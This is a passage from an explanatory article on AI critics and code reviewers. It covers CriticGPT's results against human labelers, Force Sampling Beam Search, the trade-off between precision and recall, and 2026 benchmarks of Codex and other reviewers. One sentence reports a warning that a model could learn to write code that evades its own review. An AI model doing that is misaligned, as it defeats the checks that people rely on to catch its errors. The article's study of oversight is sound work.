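Such checks are easier to arrange for repair than for critique. A repair model succeeds if the tests pass, while a critic also has to explain the bug so that a person can follow it. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this difficulty by rewarding their code critic based only on whether another model used its feedback to produce a correct program. Their method needs no inserted bugs or human rankings, but it does need an automatic way to check the revised program. McAleese and colleagues chose tampering because they wanted a method that would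 also work for long, open-ended tasks that have no such check.

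## Did CriticGPT find more bugs than people, and did it help them?

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than OpenAI's labelers did. Labelers who started from its critiques wrote more comprehensive reviews than labelers who worked alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The assisted labelers mainly contributed by removing false claims. On hard competition problems, critiques did not significantly help people tell a working program from a broken one. Later experiments suggest that people who start from an AI's review tend not to go far beyond it, so the benefit depends heavily on how good the AI is.

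### CriticGPT against labelers

The people in the comparison came from the pool of labelers who produced ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to review a program. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks. They declined only 4%, usually because the task was broken or not in English.

Other labelers then rated several critiques of the same program side by side, without knowing who or what wrote each one. On programs with inserted bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also caught far more of the bugs than people did, as did ChatGPT when McAleese and colleagues simply prompted it to write critiques.

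The test partly favored CriticGPT, which had trained on bugs inserted by the same pool of people. But ChatGPT had no such training and still beat the labelers. The people who inserted the bugs also tried to pick ones that a critic sometimes missed, which should have made the test harder for models.

McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to find out why they did worse, and gave three reasons in order of importance:

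1. Labelers without help made fewer comments.
2. They sometimes lacked specialized knowledge, for example of a particular Python library.
3. Some of the bugs were simply hard to find.

The first reason suggests that part of the difference lies in how much people wrote, not in what they were able to find.

One of the paper's examples illustrates the second reason. A user wants a Python function that opens files only if they are inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with `/safedir`. CriticGPT identified two flaws in this check. A folder with a similar name, such as `/safedir_old`, would also pass, and a symbolic link, which redirects to another location, could lead out of the folder. A reviewer who has never dealt with this kind of security hole could easily approve the code. CriticGPT's suggested replacement, `os.path.commonpath`, fixes the first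 flaw but not the second, because it doesn't follow links.

The researchers had no doubt that some people could outperform the models of the time. They compared the models with the experienced labelers OpenAI employed, which is the relevant comparison for RLHF but provides little evidence of how the models compare with the best software engineers.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) later compared AI with more specialized people, in scientific peer review. Forty-five scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The AI reviewers raised significant issues at a higher rate than the best human reviewer of each paper, but they also made more points that were wrong or unclear. GPT-5.2's reviews matched or exceeded the top-rated human review on nearly half of the papers. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro ranked between the top-rated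 and lowest-rated human reviewers.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a similar verdict from participants in a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, an AI conference. In a survey with 5,834 responses, they preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But the AI reviews were too long for many readers and did not reliably separate important issues from minor ones.

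### Elo scores and the value of critique training

McAleese and colleagues summarized their comparisons with Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. They fitted one score to each critic so that the differences between scores matched the labelers' preferences as closely as possible. If critics A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the estimated win rate of A over B is:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

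If A leads by 200 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.32, so A's win rate is 1/1.32, or 76%. The win rate depends only on the difference between the scores, so the researchers could set the human critiques' score to zero. A win rate above 80% corresponds to a lead of more than 240 points.

The researchers also compared models of many sizes, the smallest using about one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pre-training compute (the computation used to learn from text). Larger models missed fewer inserted bugs. At the same size, CriticGPT missed substantially fewer than ChatGPT, even without its search for longer critiques. By extending ChatGPT's trend, the researchers estimated that it would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many bugs as this version of CriticGPT.

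This shows that a modest amount of specialized training can help as much as a large increase in scale, but the figure of 30 is rough. The researchers called the extrapolation naive, and it goes well beyond the largest model they tested. It also applies only to inserted bugs, which CriticGPT had trained on. On ChatGPT's own bugs, CriticGPT without the search could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, so the same calculation would give a much less impressive result.

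### Labelers as editors

To test whether CriticGPT helped people, the researchers gave labelers a review form already filled in with the model's critique. Labelers could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own. Other labelers then rated the resulting critiques the same way as before.

Labelers with CriticGPT's help wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than labelers working alone, on both inserted and detected bugs. Their critiques were not more comprehensive than those CriticGPT wrote alone. They reported fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT, but more than labelers working alone.

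The labelers' edits explain this pattern. Labelers often left CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded a comment or added one, so they were mostly filtering its list. Filtering can improve precision but not recall. In the earlier example, a critic reports five problems, three of them real, in a program with four bugs. A labeler who deletes both false reports raises precision from 60% to 100%, but recall stays at 75% unless the labeler finds the fourth bug. If the labeler also deletes a real report by mistake, recall falls to 50%.

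CriticGPT helped people a lot. People helped CriticGPT mainly by reducing false reports, which can still be valuable for training data because a false report may lead a labeler to mark down a good answer. But the experiment does not show that labelers could find many of the bugs CriticGPT missed.

### What the 60% and 63% figures mean

OpenAI announced that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time." This figure comes from having another labeler compare two critiques of the same program, one written with CriticGPT's help and one without. The critiques written with help had a win rate of 60.4%, which is not a measure of their accuracy.

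A win rate does not measure how many more bugs the better critique found. Because a tie counts as half a win, it also does not show how often one critique was better. Labelers could have produced the 60.4% by preferring the assisted critique in 60.4% of comparisons and the other in 39.6%, or by preferring the assisted critique in 20.8% and calling the rest ties.

The figure of 63% is confusing in another way, because it stands for two different results. The paper's abstract uses it for CriticGPT's win rate over people, and OpenAI's announcement uses it for CriticGPT's win rate over ChatGPT. Both round to 63%, and both come from detected bugs:

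| Comparison on detected bugs | Win rate | 69% interval | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 58–67% |
| Person with CriticGPT over a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% | 56–65% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% | 57–69% |

McAleese and colleagues reported 69% intervals, which extend about one standard error on each side. The last column gives estimated 95% intervals, which are more common and about twice as wide. All three 95% intervals are entirely above 50%, so the preferences are unlikely to be due to chance.

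In the first two rows, CriticGPT alone did about as well against the same baseline as CriticGPT with labelers editing its critiques. Removing false claims therefore did not make the critiques clearly more popular overall, even though OpenAI had told labelers to prefer accurate ones.

CriticGPT's win rate against people was above 80% on inserted bugs, but its lead was much smaller on detected bugs. This is probably because detected bugs are easier for people and less like the bugs CriticGPT trained on.

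Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a professor at MIT, was cautiously optimistic about CriticGPT in a Wired interview. According to MIT News, he said the tool might greatly improve individual capabilities and eventually help make feedback more effective.

### Choosing between two competition programs

The results so far are about what people write about a single program, but in RLHF the reward model learns from labelers' choices between answers. McAleese and colleagues tested such choices directly, using problems like those in programming competitions, which come with tests that show whether a program works.

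For each hard problem, the researchers sampled programs from ChatGPT until they had one that passed the tests and one that failed. Labelers from the usual pool had 20 minutes to pick the working program, with or without an AI critique of each one. They could not run the code. They chose correctly less often on harder problems. Critiques appeared to help slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers described the results as "broadly negative."

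The researchers suspected that the models had used far more computation to write the programs than to criticize them. ChatGPT rarely solved these problems, so it took many attempts to get a working program. The critic wrote only one critique of each program and did not spot the bugs in the failing ones. The critic was also an early model of GPT-4's size that did not use the search. The researchers did not test whether many more critiques, or much longer ones, would have helped.

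The ban on running code may have contributed too. Labelers had to check critiques by tracing difficult programs by hand, so they may have found even correct critiques hard to trust.

Similarly, the summary critiques of 2022 helped people notice more flaws but did not clearly help them choose the better of two answers. There is therefore no strong evidence that either generation of critics improved people's choices, although both choice experiments used relatively weak critics. McAleese and colleagues expected the competition test to become more useful as critics improve, because people's low accuracy on the hardest problems leaves plenty of room for critics to help.

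### Later tests with programmers

An experiment by another group comes closest to OpenAI's design, and its results were less encouraging. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) inserted 48 issues into small Python and Java programs, then had 29 developers write 72 reviews of the programs. Most of the issues made the code harder to maintain. The others were functional bugs, such as a number converter that used base 8 instead of 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

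Developers worked under three conditions:

| Starting point | Inserted issues found (median) | Minutes per review (mean) | Confidence out of 5 (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 42 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 56 | 3.7 |
| A review that named every inserted issue | Usually 100% | 57 | 3.8 |

The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the inserted issues on average. If developers had kept all of those and searched as successfully as they did without a review, they could have found up to about 70%, assuming people and GPT-4 tend to miss different issues. Instead, they found no more than developers who started without a review.

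In the study by Tufano and colleagues, developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised, mostly commented on the lines it had already flagged, and found hardly any of the inserted issues it had missed. They reported more issues in total, but the additional ones were mostly minor. The researchers therefore recommend showing the AI's review only after the person has written their own. OpenAI's experiment did not test whether labelers would find more bugs this way, because they saw CriticGPT's critique from the start.

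These findings can be reconciled with OpenAI's, because in both experiments people mostly accepted or rejected what the AI had written and added little. CriticGPT was better than the labelers at finding bugs, so starting from its critique improved their performance. GPT-4 found fewer of the inserted issues than developers working alone, so its review was less useful to them. When developers started from a complete review, their final reviews were nearly complete too.

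GPT-4's review had almost no estimated effect on the odds of finding an inserted issue, but the 95% interval runs from about halving the odds to doubling them. With only 24 reviews per condition, the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

Starting from an AI's suggestion can also change judgments that have no single right answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 people who labeled texts for subjective tasks. Suggestions from a language model did not make people faster, but did make them feel more confident and moved their labels toward the model's. When the researchers used these labels to grade a model, its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels. A developer who tests a model with assisted labels may be measuring agreement with the assistant. McAleese and colleagues raised a related concern, that critics could remove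 some human biases but add consistent new ones to the training data.

Explanations of code seem to help less than critiques of it. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, lines of code that check whether a function's result is right. In one example, a function reports whether any two numbers in a list are close together. The assertion is meant to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skips every pair of equal values, so it rejects the correct result for the list [2, 2].

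Programmers correctly judged 74% of the sound assertions but only 49% of the faulty ones, and felt about equally confident in both cases. AI-written comments explaining the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. Inaccurate or incomplete comments led to worse judgments than accurate ones, but still raised confidence from 3.99 out of 5 with no comment to 4.25.

These comments described what an assertion supposedly checked, not what was wrong with it. A critique would have pointed out the skipped pairs, which a programmer could confirm by trying [2, 2]. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the results for CriticGPT, but it shows that an explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

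### When do people and AI do better together?

Jain and colleagues pointed out that CriticGPT helped individual labelers but did not enable them to outperform it. This is common. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, and outperformed both when the people were better.

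One well-known exception is a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, which McAleese and colleagues cite as support for scalable oversight. People who could talk to a language model answered exam questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right when the conversation went beyond one exchange. Much of the success could have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model, which works only as long as people know things the model doesn't.

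To limit this advantage, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions that required specialized knowledge. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of them read its arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This helped when GPT-4's own answer was wrong, but not overall. In a second experiment, people checked GPT-4's long answers online, some with its guidance on how to research them. People with and without the guidance became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

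A more favorable result comes from Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They gave people exam questions that most of them found too hard, along with two AI answers to each. Some people also saw two AI critiques that compared the answers:

| Exam and model | People alone | With AI answers | With AI answers and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
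| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% |

In all three cases, people who saw the critiques were also more accurate than the AI judging the same material. However, most of the improvement came from seeing the answers. With 64 questions per exam, the critiques added only one to five correct answers, which could be due to chance. Adding critiques of the critiques lowered accuracy slightly each time. The results lean in the same direction as OpenAI's but are weak evidence on their own.

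Letting a second AI reply may help people more than a one-sided argument. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that one critique might be much weaker than a longer procedure such as debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a single AI adviser in experiments with 507 people. Participants had to pick the true statement from a pair about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. By design, about half started with a false belief about the topic.

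People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% when two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements. When one copy argued for a statement that was as likely to be false as true, their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Even after a debate, people did only modestly better than guessing. A critic also differs from the single copy, because its task is to find real flaws rather than defend an assigned position. Still, the result suggests that people judge an argument better when they also see the case against it, and OpenAI's labelers did not see that opposing case.

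In the clearest case of people improving on a stronger AI, the two divided the work. An AI fact-checker built by Jain and colleagues was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people. The researchers kept its verdict where its confidence was high and used people's majority vote for the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when those people could see the evidence the fact-checker had found. It helped because people judged only the sentences on which they were better than the AI. OpenAI did not select programs this way, so its labelers also edited critiques of programs where CriticGPT was much more likely than they were to find the bug.

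## How is catching more bugs traded against false alarms and nitpicks?

A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs but also raises more false alarms and nitpicks. For CriticGPT, OpenAI built a search that lets developers choose how long and how cautious the critiques are without retraining the model. Nobody has tested which choice produces the best training data. For the code reviewer in Codex, its later coding agent, OpenAI chose fewer, more reliable comments because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Independent tests in 2026 found that Codex comments sparingly and misses problems that are found by reviewers that comment more.

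### Why longer critiques contain more mistakes

Throughout the CriticGPT project, McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug. Longer critiques were also more likely to contain a hallucinated bug (a reported problem that doesn't exist) or a nitpick (a complaint too minor to be useful). Models that hallucinated more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

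A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each claim has a 30% chance of naming a particular bug and a 20% chance of being false, independently of the other claims. A critique with n claims then catches the bug with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ and contains at least one false claim with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ:

| Claims in the critique | Catches the bug | Contains a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% |
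| 4 | 76% | 59% |
| 8 | 94% | 83% |

A claim is equally likely to be true in all three rows. A real critic probably faces a worse trade-off, because it tends to run out of good objections, which makes its later claims less likely to be true.

Critique length also affects the published error rates, because labelers marked whether a critique had at least one nitpick or hallucinated bug. A long critique was therefore more likely to fail than a short one of equal accuracy. ChatGPT had the highest rates, followed by CriticGPT, labelers with CriticGPT's help, and labelers working alone. Some of the labelers' advantage must come from making fewer comments. CriticGPT was also more concise than ChatGPT, which would lower its rates too. CriticGPT's rates were substantially lower than ChatGPT's, but McAleese and colleagues still described its absolute rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs as "quite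 high."

### One security hole and two weak complaints

CriticGPT's full critique of the `/safedir` program contains both valuable and doubtful comments. The valuable one concerns the test that ChatGPT's code uses to keep users inside the folder:

`if not absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir):`

The function `startswith` compares characters and ignores where a folder's name ends. A request for `/safedir-other/passwords.txt` therefore passes the test because the path begins with `/safedir`, although the file is in a different folder. The code does block a more familiar trick, requesting `/safedir/../etc/passwd`. The two dots mean "go up one folder," so the absolute path is `/etc/passwd`, which fails the test. A labeler can confirm the flaw by creating `/safedir-other` and requesting a file from it.

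The critique also contains two weaker complaints. The first is that the code opens files only for reading, which "ignores potential use-cases needing write or other file accesses." The user had not asked to write to files, and read-only access is the safer choice. The second is that the code catches every kind of error and prints a message about it, which might reveal sensitive details. This could matter on a public server but is minor in a short example. The critique ends with a demand that all these issues be addressed, as if they were equally serious.

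McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the minor issues. If only the first comment counts as useful, the critique's precision is one in three. The critique is still valuable because many reviewers would overlook the security hole, but the labeler must work out which comment matters.

That can be difficult. In another sample, CriticGPT reviewed a person's code for encrypting messages. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of its comments is a hallucinated bug, but don't say which. One comment correctly warns that the code discards the authentication tag, a short value that reveals whether someone has altered the message. Another claims that the code imports the `pycryptodome` library as `Crypto` instead of its preferred name, `Cryptodome`. In fact, that library installs as `Crypto`, while a separate edition uses `Cryptodome`. Both comments sound equally knowledgeable,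 so a labeler who had never used the library would have to look this up.

### Forcing the critic to continue

Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT cautious. Without a search, its critiques had much higher precision than ChatGPT's but lower recall, and on ChatGPT's own bugs they could be less comprehensive. McAleese and colleagues attributed this partly to caution and partly to having used less computation to train CriticGPT.

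Their remedy was Force Sampling Beam Search. A beam search builds up several candidate texts in parallel and continues only the best few. This version also forces the critic to keep finding passages to criticize:

1. **Force a quotation.** In CriticGPT's format, three backticks open a quoted piece of code, and a comment on it follows. The program adds the backticks itself, so the critic has to quote something. It then samples four continuations.
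2. **Keep the best two.** The reward model scores the four candidates.
3. **Force another quotation.** The program removes the marker that ends each surviving critique, and also removes the last paragraph if it quotes no code. It adds the backticks again and samples four continuations of each survivor.
4. **Repeat.** There are four rounds of sampling in total, and the best two critiques go forward each time.
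5. **Choose one critique.** The program considers the critiques from every round, including the short early ones, and picks the one with the highest total:

total = reward score + bonus × number of quoted passages

The first round starts from one empty critique and produces 4 candidates. Each of the other three rounds starts from 2 survivors and produces 2 × 4 = 8 candidates. The final choice is therefore among 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques. With n continuations per critique, k survivors and d rounds, the total is n × [k × (d − 1) + 1].

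The bonus controls the balance. Suppose the search has produced three good candidates, with 2, 4 and 6 quoted passages and reward scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. Their totals depend on the bonus as follows:

| Bonus per passage | 2 passages | 4 passages | 6 passages | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 passages |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 4 passages |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 6 passages |

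The bonus is how much reward score the developer will give up for one more quoted passage. It applies only in the last step, so the developer can change it and choose again from the same 28 critiques.

The search's design has two weaknesses. Every quoted passage earns the same bonus, whether the comment on it concerns a security hole or a harmless read-only setting, so only the reward score can favor the serious comment. The reward model was also trained on labelers' rankings. If labelers tend to believe a certain kind of false claim, the reward model will score it highly, and drawing 28 candidates makes the search more likely to select a critique containing such a claim. The results used labelers' ratings of the selected critiques rather than the reward model's scores, so errors in those scores did not directly distort the results, but they could still limit how good the critiques were.

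### The frontier, and the teams beyond it

McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the bonus, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five quoted passages. Their standard version of CriticGPT uses the value that averages four.

"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" measured how comprehensive the critiques were at each search setting and how well they avoided nitpicks and hallucinated bugs, using programs with bugs that ChatGPT itself had made. The results form a Pareto frontier, a curve along which improving one measure worsens the other. The search makes the balance adjustable but doesn't remove the trade-off.

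The researchers also combined the search and the critique reward model with ordinary ChatGPT. Its critiques became more comprehensive, averaging four to seven quoted passages, but they did not reach high precision at any setting. The reward model can only select from the critiques it is given, so the critic's training still mattered.

When labelers edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results had fewer false and trivial claims than a model alone could achieve at the same level of comprehensiveness. The labelers mostly removed items from its list. A person can delete the complaint about read-only access and keep the one about `startswith`, while the bonus can only make the whole critique longer or shorter.

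This comparison leaves out the labeler's time. A model can write 28 critiques without using any of it, but a labeler has to check each comment. The team therefore gets a better result by using more labeler time, which critics are supposed to save.

### Which balance gives the best training data?

McAleese and colleagues did not know which point on the frontier would be best for RLHF. A missed bug can lead a labeler to prefer a broken program, and a hallucinated one can lead them to mark down a good program. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that labelers sometimes made mistakes after seeing hallucinated bugs.

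Consistent false alarms do more damage than scattered ones, whose effects largely average out. If a critic wrongly flagged every function that opens files only for reading, and labelers believed it, training could teach a chat model to request unnecessary write access.

McAleese and colleagues say the ideal experiment would collect RLHF data separately for each setting of the critic, but they considered this too expensive. One group of labelers could work with two-passage critiques, another with five-passage critiques, and a third with none, all for the same number of hours. The researchers would then train a separate reward model and chat model on each group's ratings, and compare the programs the chat models write, using tests and expert reviews that the critics had not influenced. The best setting may also depend on the labelers, because an expert can dismiss a false claim in seconds and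 so has time to read a longer list.

### When is a comment worth making?

OpenAI's Codex reviews pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a shared program. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues explained that they had built this reviewer for daily use, so they put precision first and accepted a modest loss of recall. They argued that safety tools often fail because they are too slow or noisy, and users then bypass them. More false alarms are acceptable in checks used during training, because no programmer has to read them.

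Their rule is to maximize the expected value of each comment:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Someone has to check each comment whether or not it is correct, so the checking time always counts in full. Suppose fixing a bug now saves 60 minutes of later work, checking a comment takes 6 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 12 minutes on an unnecessary change. A comment that is 50% likely to be correct then saves 30 − 6 − 6 = 18 minutes on average.

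To find the break-even probability, set the value to zero. With S for the cost saved, V for the cost of checking and F for the cost of a false alarm, this gives:

p = (V + F) / (S + F)

In the example, p = (6 + 12) / (60 + 12) = 25%. The threshold changes a great deal with the seriousness of the problem:

| Problem | Minutes saved if the comment is correct | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
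| Security hole | 600 | 3% |
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 25% |
| Misspelled note in the code | 5 | Never worth it |

The last comment would take more effort to check than it could save, so it has negative value even if it is certainly correct. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about typos in a personal research notebook. The rule can also justify reporting a security hole that probably isn't there. Maximizing value therefore differs from maximizing precision, and a team that maintains a payment system should want more warnings than someone writing a quick experiment.

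The time needed to check a comment is also hard to estimate. In a talk about the project, Trębacz said that she had several times dismissed a comment on her own code, then found after an hour of investigation that Codex was right. If checking took an hour, the ordinary bug in the table would not be worth reporting even if it were certain to be real. Clear evidence can therefore make a comment worthwhile by making it quicker to check, even when it does not make the comment more likely to be correct.

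Developers can adjust the balance with written instructions, from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to reporting as many as possible. These instructions serve the same purpose as the bonus in CriticGPT's search. When Trębacz and colleagues varied the instructions, GPT-5 showed the usual trade-off between precision and recall. GPT-5.1-Codex, with access to the whole codebase and a specially built setup, had higher precision and recall.

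### Repository access and running code

CriticGPT was given only a question and a short piece of code. A change to a large program is harder to judge in isolation, because its effects may appear in other files. Suppose a change removes a check for empty input. The changed lines alone don't show whether this is a bug. A warning is a false alarm if the function that supplies the input already rejects empty values, but the change causes a crash if another part of the program also supplies input without checking it.

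Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 identified many important problems from the changed lines alone, but also raised many false alarms. When they let it read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical issues with fewer false alarms, because it could investigate a suspicion before reporting it. Dedicated training on code review improved the results further.

For OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), experienced software engineers judged whether each model's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects were correct and important. GPT-5-Codex, the version trained for code review, was less likely than GPT-5 to make incorrect or unimportant comments. These ratings are somewhat uncertain because even experts struggle to assess comments on code they don't maintain, as Trębacz noted in her talk.

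More computation at review time also mainly improved the reviewer's calibration and reduced its false alarms. Even with a small computing budget, the reviewer caught a large share of the serious problems that people had already confirmed. The test counted only these known problems, so it could not show whether a longer review found new ones.

An AI reviewer with access to a whole repository may not use it well. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers that could read whole repositories and run programs. They ran code in only about 8% of their steps. They opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews, commented on that file in 80.2%, and correctly identified the bug in 56.2%. Most failures therefore came from misunderstanding the code rather than failing to find the right file.

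Context can also mislead models. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because it was described as working as intended in both a code comment and the description of the change. Running the code can show that such a claim is false. In another task, Claude Opus 5 installed the necessary software and built a small test program, proving that a required file was missing from the finished product.

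### Reading the deployment figures

By October 2025, Codex was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. Over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive.

Trębacz and colleagues also reported results for code that Codex had written by itself. The reviewer commented on 36% of these changes, and 46% of the comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% for changes written by people. The researchers considered these two rates similar enough to suggest that the reviewer still worked on its own model's code.

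The 52.7% response rate is encouraging but doesn't measure precision. Authors may accept a doubtful suggestion because Codex can make the edit faster than they can refute it. They may also ignore a correct comment because the problem is minor or they plan to fix it later. If precision were 52.7%, a correct comment would have to save at least 22 minutes to break even under the assumptions above.

Changing the code after a review comment doesn't prove that the problem is gone. In *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, Alenezi (2026) gives the example of a function that should accept only positive quantities but accepts −3. The programmer adds a check for negative numbers, but the function still accepts zero. Alenezi tested a rule that treats a comment as resolved once the line it refers to has changed. When a problem was still present, the rule wrongly counted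 it as resolved 72.9% of the time. The revision histories were artificial and designed to include such failures, so the figure doesn't show how common they are in practice.

Outside data show a similar response rate for Codex, but they also show that such rates are a weak measure of quality. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) collected 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on open-source Python projects. It counted a comment as resolved if someone marked the discussion as resolved on GitHub.

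| Reviewer | Comments resolved | Share of resolved comments about functional defects |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 72.9% | 18.1% |
| Cursor | 67.2% | 88.0% |
| Codex | 54.8% | 88.6% |

Copilot had the highest rate, but its resolved comments were more often about documentation or alternative ways to write the code. Developers may accept such suggestions easily because the stakes are low. Codex focused on defects, as OpenAI intended, so its lower rate does not mean its reviews are worse.

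Cynthia and colleagues also read the replies to 470 unresolved comments. Developers had in fact accepted the suggestion in 114 cases. In another 112, they explained that the code was meant to work that way, and in 67 the comment was wrong. Over 90% of all unresolved comments received no reply, so nobody knows how many of those were false alarms.

None of these figures measures how many bugs the reviewer missed. Codex left no comment on 64% of the changes it had written. Some of those changes were presumably fine, and others contained bugs that neither the reviewer nor the author noticed. The reviewer and the writer are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz also warned that the model could learn to write code that evades its own review. To find missed bugs, researchers need changes whose problems someone has identified independently.

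### Independent tests in 2026

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, tested Codex and other AI tools on problems that human reviewers had raised in 184 pull requests. They turned 234 of the reviewers' comments into automatic tests. Each tool reviewed the original code, and a coding agent then revised the code using that tool's comments. The tool got credit for each test the revised code passed.

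| Tool | Comments per pull request | All tests passed | Tests that run the code | Tests that inspect the code's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% | 38.1% | 30.7% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 24.8% | 31.0% | 23.4% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% | 38.1% | 19.8% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% | 38.1% | 16.1% |

Claude Code's reviews led to 28 more passed tests than Codex's but contained 1,012 more comments, or about 36 for each additional passed test. Codex matched Claude Code on the tests that run the code and did worse on those that check the text for a particular change. This roughly fits a reviewer that reports serious defects and leaves out design suggestions. But only 42 tests run the code, so the tie is weak evidence.

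The additional comments could still be useful. Zhang and colleagues inspected 92 comments from the four tools and judged 77 useful, although most would have earned no credit in the main test. The AI reviewers often raised valid points that the human reviewers had not mentioned.

The contrast is sharper in a test on another collection of pull requests. *OpenCodeReview* (2026), which introduces a competing tool, reports that Codex found 5% of the listed issues with a precision of 28%, while some versions of Claude Code found 23 to 29% with a precision of 7 to 8%. For every 100 listed issues, Codex would make about 18 comments to find 5, and the others would make 300 to 400 to find about 25. The test counts any comment that isn't on the list as wrong, so these precision figures are probably too low and can't be compared with the 84% of comments that Zhang and colleagues judged useful.

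Errors in the answer key can also distort the measurement of false alarms. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six AI reviewers judged programs that were supposed to be correct. They rejected 10.6% when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix. Many of these apparent false alarms were about real defects, and correcting the answer key lowered the rates to 3.7% and 5.9%. Asking for an explanation and a fix still raised the false-alarm rate by more than half, which suggests that asking a model for a critique can itself encourage it to find fault.

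A code reviewer can have high precision but very low recall. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful. The best systems, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third. GPT-5.2's comments were useful considerably more often, so two reviewers with the same recall can waste very different amounts of their users' time.

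Pereira and colleagues also had the models criticize and revise their own reviews, which increased both the share of bugs found and the share of useful comments for all four models tested. *CR-Bench* (2026), the first version of the benchmark, had found that the same technique caught more bugs but added a lot of noise. The different results show that the effect depends on the models and on how researchers score the comments.

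Newer models find far more bugs. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in February 2026, caught 47.7% of the bugs within its first five comments. By July, Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9%. On 800 pull requests from one company's private code, performance was up to 25.5% lower, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project.

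The same researchers tested the effect of asking for more comments. The standard instructions told the reviewer to report only important findings, while an alternative asked it to be comprehensive and put the most severe problems first:

| Model and instructions | Average number of comments | Bugs found in the first five comments | Bugs found in the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 3.1 | 57.3% | 59.2% |
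| GPT-5.6 Sol, comprehensive | 4.6 | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 6.3 | 71.9% | 77.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, comprehensive | 10.0 | 71.2% | 78.7% |

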